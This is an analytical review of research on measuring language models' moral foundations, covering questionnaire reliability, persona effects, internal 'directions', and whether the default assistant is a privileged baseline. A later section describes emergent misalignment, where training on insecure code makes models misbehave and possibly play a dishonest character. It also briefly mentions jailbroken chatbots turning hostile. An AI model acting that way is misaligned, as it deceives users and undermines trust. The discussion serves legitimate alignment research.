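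Nunes and colleagues conclude that both models are hypocrites, based on an unfair comparison with people. Questionnaire scores can predict people's judgments because people hold different values, but nearly 200 conversations with the same model under the same instructions don't provide nearly 200 moral outlooks. Even a perfectly principled model could fail this test, because if its values were exactly the same in every conversation, its scores would differ only by chance, and scores on one questionnaire wouldn't predict scores on the other.

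GPT-4's scores differed between conversations in a consistent way, but those differences didn't carry over to the scenarios. Its answers to items about the same foundation rose and fell together slightly more than people's do, with an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.81 against 0.74 (1 would mean perfect agreement between items). This consistency may come from the answer format. The model answered each part of the questionnaire with a single list of numbers, and every number can influence the next, so a list that starts high may stay high. Claude's alpha on the questionnaire was only 0.46.

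Later research has compared different models and looked at what they write as well as how they rate questionnaire items. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave the MFQ-30 and two tests of prejudice to 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and four sizes of Gemma 3. They used no personas and ran everything five times.

They first checked reliability, meaning whether a model gives the same answer when a change to the question shouldn't matter. Rewording the MFQ items left 41% to 85% of a model's answers unchanged, with an average of 63%. A group of 144 Americans who answered both versions also changed many of their answers, and no model was unusually inconsistent by comparison.

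Reversing the order of the answer options was a bigger problem, leaving only 40% to 72% of the MFQ answers unchanged (58% on average). Earlier research suggests that it makes little difference to people. The measure is strict, since a change from 4 to 5 counts as much as a change from 0 to 5. Models' answers also vary a little by chance, and some changed when a question mark replaced the colon at the end of the prompt. But most models gave the same answer at least 75% of the time in that test, so the order of the options has an effect beyond this variation.

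One sign that a test measures what it is supposed to measure is that its scores relate to other tests as theory predicts. Across the 17 models, higher authority scores went with more benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need protection (a correlation of 0.43), and higher fairness scores went with less hostile sexism (−0.37). Studies of people show the same pattern, and Jung and colleagues take this as confirmation that the expected relationships hold in models. However, neither correlation is statistically significant, because with only 17 models a correlation has to reach about 0.49 in either direction.

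To test whether MFQ scores predicted behaviour, Jung and colleagues asked the models for advice on 227 dilemmas, each linked to one foundation and drawn from either an existing collection or Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured the action that fitted the foundation, and its verdicts matched human ones in 88 of 100 cases. If the scores were predictive, models with high purity scores, for example, would more often give advice that upholds purity. The correlations were weakly positive at best. For the tests of sexism and racism they were negative, so models that scored as less prejudiced tended to behave in a more prejudiced way.

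The evidence on the MFQ is too weak to support Jung and colleagues' conclusion that the scores do not reflect how models actually behave. One model couldn't follow the instructions for the advice task, which left 16 models. In a sample that small, a correlation typically differs from its true value by about 0.25, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Some of the dilemmas are also doubtful measures of the foundations. One purity dilemma is about whether to confront a family friend about her body odour. In a care dilemma, John must decide whether to put down his dog after it seriously injures a child. Only putting the dog down counts as the caring choice, but a strong concern about suffering could reasonably support either option.

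The researchers offer a plausible reason why scores and behaviour might differ. Direct questions about sensitive subjects may trigger caution that a model learned in post-training, while practical requests don't. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but wrote recommendation letters that praised women for their warmth. Similarly, a model playing a harsh character might give a lower care rating but still offer the default assistant's considerate advice.

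Neither of these studies can show whether a profile measured under a persona predicts the model's other moral choices. Nunes and colleagues compared conversations with one model, and Jung and colleagues compared assistants that mostly share a similar outlook. Personas create much larger differences in the scores, so any real relationship between scores and behaviour would be easier to detect.

### Is there something inside the model that affects both?

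A persona would be more likely to change test answers and behaviour together if both depended on the same internal representation of, say, loyalty. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for such representations in seven open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, each before and after post-training.

Researchers used about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation and as many about breaches of ordinary social norms. They recorded a model's internal activity at the end of each scenario, averaged it over each set, and subtracted the social-norm average from the foundation average. The resulting direction should represent the foundation, such as loyalty, rather than mere convention.

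All five directions were present in every model before post-training. Each direction separated texts about its foundation from texts about social norms by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped heavily. Post-training strengthened some directions and weakened others. For example, it made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B.

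Yu and colleagues tested whether the directions affect answers by adding them to a model's activity, or subtracting them, while it answered the MFQ-2. In 68 of the 70 pairs of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose steadily as they added more of its direction and fell as they subtracted it. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation, because the researchers changed the activity themselves.

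The figure of 68 out of 70 makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers tried every layer of each model and kept the one with the strongest clean response. The changes were fairly small. At the highest strength in the main experiment, they came to about 0.3 points for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B and 0.5 for the post-trained Mistral 7B. By comparison, personas typically moved an item by about 0.8 points in the hundred-persona benchmark, though that benchmark used the older questionnaire and different models. Yu and colleagues also report results only for the foundation they were trying to change. In the Norwegian experiment, a similar intervention for loyalty raised authority more than loyalty, so a direction named after one foundation may affect several.

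Yu and colleagues also tested whether the same kind of intervention would affect answers to other questionnaires, using a direction that runs from authority to care. Moving a model towards care should make it value universalism and benevolence more, and tradition and conformity less. On a 21-item values questionnaire, 64 of 84 results shifted as predicted. However, some of the 84 are averages of others, and even a tiny shift counted as a success. In the post-trained Qwen2.5 14B, the strongest push towards care raised universalism by only about 0.015 points.

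Moving a model towards care should make it call itself more liberal, but the intervention had this effect in only 4 of the 14 models. In four of the seven post-trained models, the self-rating didn't change at all. Yuan and colleagues produced large political shifts with prompts, but they measured opinions on 62 separate statements, while Yu and colleagues asked a single question about the model's own ideology. Post-training may teach a model to give a fixed answer to that question, in which case its description of itself could stay the same while its opinions change.

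These experiments support the idea that one internal change can affect answers to more than one questionnaire. They measured only ratings, so they aren't evidence about behaviour, and they included no personas. Researchers could next measure how far each persona prompt moves a model's activity along these directions, then check whether that distance predicts the persona's choices as well as its scores.

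### What a direct test would need

No study covered here has compared the profiles of many personas with the same personas' other moral choices. Most of the materials for such a study already exist. Researchers could give a model the hundred personas from the benchmark, have each persona fill in the MFQ, and, in separate conversations, ask each for advice on a better set of dilemmas. A hundred personas would be enough to clearly distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from zero.

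Even a strong correlation between a persona's questionnaire scores and its other moral choices could come from the persona's description alone. A persona described as an injured factory worker who wants compensation will probably rate fairness highly and also advise others to demand what they are owed. A reader could predict both from the prompt. The scores are informative only if adding them improves on predictions made from the description.

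The sceptical statistician would be a more informative case because its description doesn't obviously imply its low scores. If its advice were as kind as other personas' advice, the low care score would reflect a reluctance to use the top of the rating scale. If its advice were colder, the questionnaire would have measured something the description doesn't mention.

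## Is the default assistant a baseline or one persona among many?

Models' default profiles can differ from one another as much as personas do, although persona studies usually measure each persona's effect from the model's default. Without a persona, GPT-4.1 and its smallest version, GPT-4.1 Nano, were 1.46 points apart per foundation on average. By comparison, the Christmas traditionalist in the hundred-persona benchmark was 1.36 points from the average default.

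### Fifteen default profiles

The average default profile of the fifteen models that Costa and colleagues tested is high on care and fairness and low on purity, but some models are a long way from it:

| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.13 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.00 | 4.73 | 2.98 | 3.18 | 3.32 |
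| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 4.50 | 4.33 | 1.82 | 2.33 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.57 | 4.72 | 2.95 | 3.20 | 2.55 |
| Grok 4 | 3.97 | 4.32 | 2.55 | 2.53 | 1.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.50 | 3.83 | 1.83 | 2.17 | 2.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

One simple way to summarize a profile is to subtract its average on the three binding foundations from its average on care and fairness. In the 2012 American data, this gap is about 1.6 points for liberals and 0.2 for conservatives. GPT-4.1's gap is 3.1, an exaggerated version of the liberal pattern. GPT-4.1 Nano's gap is 0.5, because its profile is nearly flat.

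Larger models often score lower on the binding foundations. This is true within the GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Llama 4 families, but not within Gemini 2.5, where Flash Lite scores lower than Flash. In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-5 scored 0.75 on purity and GPT-5 Nano scored 2.98.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's row is probably not a real profile, because its standard errors could come from only one or two rated items per foundation. The standard error is 1.00 for fairness and 0.50 for purity, while care, loyalty and authority have none. These errors reflect how much the items within a foundation differ. Two fairness items rated 2 and 4 would give exactly 3.00 ± 1.00, two purity items rated 2 and 3 would give 2.50 ± 0.50, and a single item rated 2 would give 2.00 with no error.

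Six answers per foundation could produce the same figures, but only if Claude gave a 2 to every care, loyalty and authority item, a 0 to two fairness items and a 5 to three others. More likely, it refused most of the questions when asked for its own view, leaving one or two valid answers per foundation. The paper doesn't report how many answers were valid, so this is unconfirmed. Without Sonnet, the average rises from 4.11 to 4.27 for care and from 4.41 to 4.51 for fairness.

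Models also vary similarly on a different test. Kirgis had 21 models from six companies, released up to 2025, rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenarios, and compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans. The models ranked the kinds of violation in roughly the same order as the Americans did, but on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently.

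The gap was widest for loyalty, especially in OpenAI's models. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies reward in post-training. In one scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year, which a model trained to value candour might not rate as very wrong.

Models from the same company tended to have similar profiles. Within most companies, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average, with more weight on care, fairness and liberty and less on loyalty and authority. This matches the contrast between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Nano on the MFQ. But there were only two to six models from each company, and the more capable ones were often also newer, so changes in post-training, rather than capability, could explain the trend.

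The scoring method also differed between companies. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, Kirgis multiplied each of the three most likely ratings by its probability and added the results, apparently without rescaling the probabilities so they add up to 1. If the three ratings have a total probability of 95%, a score that should be 3 comes out as 2.85. This would make those models look slightly more lenient on everything, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's models stand out on loyalty.

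### Why studies disagree about whom the default resembles

Published studies seem to give three different answers about which political side the default assistant resembles. A 2023 study found that GPT-3's default profile was closest to conservatives'. In 2025, one study concluded that open-weight models lean left, and another that the default resembles neither side. The results differ partly because a flat profile, with similar scores on every foundation, looks conservative.

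The table compares four profiles with those of liberals and conservatives in the 2012 data. Each distance is the sum of the absolute differences across the five foundations.

| Profile | Distance from liberals | Distance from conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the fifteen models | 1.44 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.89 | 7.29 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3.93 | 3.23 |
| A rating of 3 for every item | 3.91 | 1.03 |

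The average default is much closer to liberals than to conservatives. GPT-4.1 is also closer to liberals, though it isn't close to either group, and GPT-4.1 Nano is slightly closer to conservatives. The last row is for an imaginary respondent who answers 3 to every question. This respondent is closer to conservatives than any of the models are, because conservatives weight the foundations about equally.

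The imaginary respondent's distances nearly match those of GPT-3's DaVinci2 version, which was 4.03 from the anonymous liberals and 1.23 from the anonymous conservatives. The human samples differ, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, DaVinci2's scores could look conservative only because it interpreted the questionnaire poorly.

Abdulhai and colleagues offer a different explanation. Most of the GPT-3 and PaLM models they tested were closest to conservatives, whereas DaVinci3, which probably had more post-training, was closest to moderate Koreans. They suggest that the training text leaned slightly conservative and that training with human feedback corrected this. Both explanations fit the results. But DaVinci3 was further from people overall than DaVinci2 was, so moderate Koreans may just have been the closest of nine poor matches.

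The finding that open-weight models lean left is weak evidence about their defaults. Münker ran twelve models without a persona, but the published comparison with people includes only the liberal, moderate and conservative personas. Even the moderate persona, which might be expected to be nearest to the default, was closer to American conservatives than to American liberals in at least eight of the twelve models.

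Smith-Vaniz and colleagues compared the models' default answers with people's and found that they matched neither liberals' nor conservatives', largely because the models agreed with almost everything more than people did. Once that tendency to agree is subtracted, the default answers differ from liberals' by a total of 2.6 points and from conservatives' by only 0.6, so the models' pattern of scores resembles that of conservatives, but with higher scores overall.

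That doesn't make the four models conservative either, because a tendency to agree also flattens a profile. One of the four was GPT-4o Mini, whose default scores in the benchmark table are above 2.9 on every foundation. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues also ran this model at temperatures of 1 and 2, compared with 0.1 in the benchmark. If there are only two possible ratings, one with a 98% probability at a temperature of 1 has about an 88% probability at a temperature of 2. Random answers pull averages towards the middle of the scale, which makes the foundations look more alike.

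The studies also used different items and prompts. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues revised their prompt until Claude stopped refusing or adding explanations, whereas Costa and colleagues asked for reasons.

The evidence suggests that assistants from 2024 and 2025 show a liberal pattern by default, often a stronger one than real liberals show. The pattern appears in two different tests, and a flat response style can't produce it. But the comparison with people depends on the country, since the default scores of Gemma 4, a 2026 model, were fairly typical of Norwegians.

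### The case for one persona among many

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, argues that a chatbot is always playing a character, even when nobody has asked it to. The paper compares a chatbot with a person playing twenty questions. The person chooses an object at the start and sticks to it, but a language model asked to think of an object hasn't necessarily chosen one. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

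On this account, a model in conversation can continue as any character that fits the text so far, and the range of characters narrows as the conversation goes on. A jailbroken chatbot that turns hostile has started playing a different character. It hasn't revealed its true self, because there is no true self behind the characters.

The default profile would then come from whichever characters fit a short prompt containing a question and a rating scale. A persona prompt changes which characters fit, but the model produces its answers the same way.

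In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), published by Anthropic, Samuel Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a default profile describes the Assistant, which is stable but is only one of many characters the model can play.

The benchmark offers some support for the view that the default assistant is one persona among many, because the average default profile is well within the range of ordinary personas. An earlier version of the paper gives scores for fourteen randomly chosen personas, and the closest to the average default is a government official who enforces fair-trade rules in the coffee industry. The two profiles differ by less than 0.2 points per foundation. The director of a local health clinic is almost as close.

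The default assistant also answers no more consistently than the characters do. If a model had settled values, its answers might be expected to vary less when it answers as itself than when it plays a character. The table compares the average standard deviation of repeated answers with and without a character, calculated from Costa and Vicente's results for the original versions of four models.

| Model | No persona | Hundred personas |
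|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Three of the four models varied more without a persona. The evidence is modest because each default figure is based on only thirty items, so a few uncertain ones can dominate it. Loyalty items account for more than half of GPT-4.1's figure. A persona may also make the answer more obvious. For example, a football fan's view of loyalty is easier to guess than an assistant's.

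Personas can also erase the default's most prominent values. Costa and Vicente had the four models play eight toxic characters, including a vindictive gossip columnist and a ruthless hedge-fund executive. Qwen3-235B scores 4.50 on care by default, but it scored exactly 0 when playing five of the eight characters, giving every care item the lowest possible rating each time. Care scores change less than those for most foundations under everyday personas, such as jazz pianists and tour guides, but this result suggests that is because little in those roles calls for a lower score.

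Someone who considers the default special could answer that the Assistant, though a character, isn't equivalent to the others. A model plays the Assistant without being told to and returns to it in a new conversation, but it has to be told to play the gossip columnist. The twenty-questions comparison also fits some models better than others. If many characters were equally compatible with the default prompt, repeated answers should vary a lot, but they hardly vary at the benchmark's low temperature.

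### The case for a privileged baseline

Companies design post-training around the assistant. They choose examples of how it should behave, reward the answers they want and test the result before release. They don't do this for a persona such as a Himalayan tour guide. The assistant is also the persona many users talk to, so a fault in its profile matters more than a fault in one of a hundred invented personas.

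Evidence from inside the model also suggests that the default assistant has a special status. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues recorded the internal activity of several open-weight models playing a wide range of characters. The characters differed most along a direction that ran from the default assistant and similar roles to characters very unlike an assistant.

Lu and colleagues also changed the activity directly. Pushing it away from the assistant end made the model more likely to claim another identity, and a strong push often produced a mystical or theatrical style. Pushing it towards the assistant end reinforced helpful and harmless behaviour. The direction therefore has some causal effect on which character the model plays, and the default assistant has an unusual place among those characters.

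This is good evidence that models represent the assistant distinctly, but the assistant could still be a character. Lu and colleagues found a similar direction in models before post-training, where it was associated with helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. The assistant seems to be built partly from characters the model had already learned, as the persona selection model predicts.

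A defender of the role-play account could add that the assistant's importance to users doesn't make it more than a role, just as the part an actor is famous for is still a part. The internal direction also measures how assistant-like a model's state is, not how much the model values care or loyalty. Researchers could connect the two by giving the model the MFQ at several points along the direction. If the profile changed smoothly as the model moved away from the assistant, the default would at least be a natural end point from which to measure personas, but if it changed erratically, the direction would be of little use for interpreting moral foundations scores.

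### What harmful training does to the default

The two accounts make different predictions about what happens when someone retrains the assistant. In 2025, researchers found that training a model on code with hidden security flaws could make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. According to the persona selection model, this training makes a malicious or sarcastic character more likely to appear, because a competent, well-meaning assistant wouldn't secretly write dangerous code.

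Costa and Vicente tested this explanation with the MFQ. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on a matched set of secure code, then measured the default profile and the answers under the hundred benchmark personas. The results for GPT-4o show the pattern most clearly:

| GPT-4o | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, default | 4.42 | 4.28 | 2.38 | 2.35 | 1.83 |
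| After secure code, default | 4.68 | 4.85 | 2.55 | 2.43 | 1.33 |
| After insecure code, default | 4.20 | 5.00 | 4.67 | 5.00 | 4.52 |
| Original model, toxic characters | 0.95 | 1.00 | 3.77 | 4.22 | 3.17 |

After training on insecure code, care and fairness scores stayed high and the other three foundations rose to similar levels, flattening the default profile. If the training had produced a villainous persona like the toxic characters, care and fairness should have collapsed. GPT-4.1 changed in much the same way, as did DeepSeek V3.1 in an earlier version of the paper. The default profile flattened less in Qwen3-235B and did not flatten in Qwen3.5, which appears in the newest version.

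After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's answers under personas became more extreme, and the share of ratings at either end of the scale (0 or 5) rose from 19% to 73%. Some of this comes from training on code of any kind, because the share also rose to 48% after secure code. On fairness, GPT-4o's moral susceptibility (S) fell from 0.64 to 0.26 after secure code, probably because most personas moved up towards 5. But it rose to 1.74 after insecure code, which is about the value S would have if six in seven personas answered 5 and the seventh answered 0.

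Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse. They propose that the training damaged the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent, in addition to any shift towards darker characters. The fall in repeatability fits this idea, although training on secure code also caused a large fall.

The rise in S is harder to interpret. A model that turned every 4 into a 5 and every 1 into a 0 would have a higher S even if it matched its answers to the characters as well as before. One could test for this by checking whether the personas keep their order. If the Galatasaray fan, for example, still has one of the highest loyalty scores after the training, the model has exaggerated its characters, whereas a scrambled order means it no longer matches its answers to them.

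The flat default also has more than one possible explanation. Nearly all MFQ items are worded so that a higher rating means more moral concern, so a model that chose 5 regardless of the question would get a near-perfect score on every foundation. The questionnaire's check item about being good at math would detect this, but the study used only the thirty scored items. The model could also be playing a dishonest character. All eight toxic characters are openly cruel or fanatical, whereas a manipulative one might claim to care about everything. The results are therefore evidence against a simple switch to an openly villainous character, but not against the persona selection model as a whole.

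The secure-code results mildly support the view that the default is privileged. Training on secure code moved GPT-4o's default by only 0.32 points per foundation, compared with 1.71 for insecure code, so the profile can persist through some further training. But one pass through the insecure-code examples, which contained no moral statements, was enough to replace it. A default profile belongs to a particular version of a model, and a company that updates the model under the same name could change the profile without intending to.

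### Three meanings of "baseline"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "baseline" to mean three things: a control condition in an experiment, a description of how a deployed model behaves, and the model's own values. The default profile works much better for some of these uses than for others.

The default assistant is a useful control condition whether it is a baseline or one persona among many, because it lets researchers change only the persona, as Haslett and colleagues did. Refusals can still spoil the comparison, as they may have done for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

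Even a clean comparison with the default shows only how a character differs from the assistant, not how it differs from other people. In the earlier version of the benchmark, the average loyalty score was 2.45 for the default and 3.16 across all the personas. The Galatasaray fan scored 4.72, which is 2.27 points above the default but only 1.56 above the persona average. Nearly a third of the apparent effect of being a football fan therefore comes from giving the model any persona with a job, a hobby or a home town.

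A researcher who wants to know what a specific detail contributes should compare the persona with similar ones that lack the detail, rather than with the default assistant. The benchmark's measure of susceptibility already excludes the default.

The default profile only partly describes how deployed models behave. Abdulhai and colleagues assumed that GPT-3's unprompted answers reflected what it might say "in any application". That was already doubtful in 2023, when developers were building products by adding their own instructions to the model. It is more doubtful for today's chatbots, which come with a company's system prompt and may remember earlier conversations. Questionnaire scores also have not yet been shown to predict a model's advice well.

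The profile is most informative about settings close to the test, such as a developer's program that sends short questions about values without a system prompt. It also gives a developer who replaces GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 Nano to save money some reason to check whether the product now treats tradition and authority differently, though the scores alone can't establish whether it does.

The default profile is weak evidence of the model's own values. Those values should stay stable under changes unrelated to morality, and they should guide what the model does. But reversing the rating scale changes some default profiles as much as a persona does, and the link between scores and choices is unproven. A model's care score can fall to zero when it is told to play someone cruel, though this is weaker evidence, since a kind person can also fill in a questionnaire as a cruel character would. It matters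 more whether some of the assistant's outlook still affects the model's actions while it plays the role.

Under both the role-play account and the persona selection model, the default profile describes a character. Neither settles whether it makes sense to look for values beyond the character's. If Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds are right, there are none to find. Someone who considers the assistant privileged could reply that a model's only possible values are those that operate whenever no instruction overrides them. The MFQ can't settle this, because both sides expect the same ratings from it. Better evidence would come from tests that give a persona a real decision to make and a reason to act against the assistant's values, so that researchers could see whether the persona or those values prevail.
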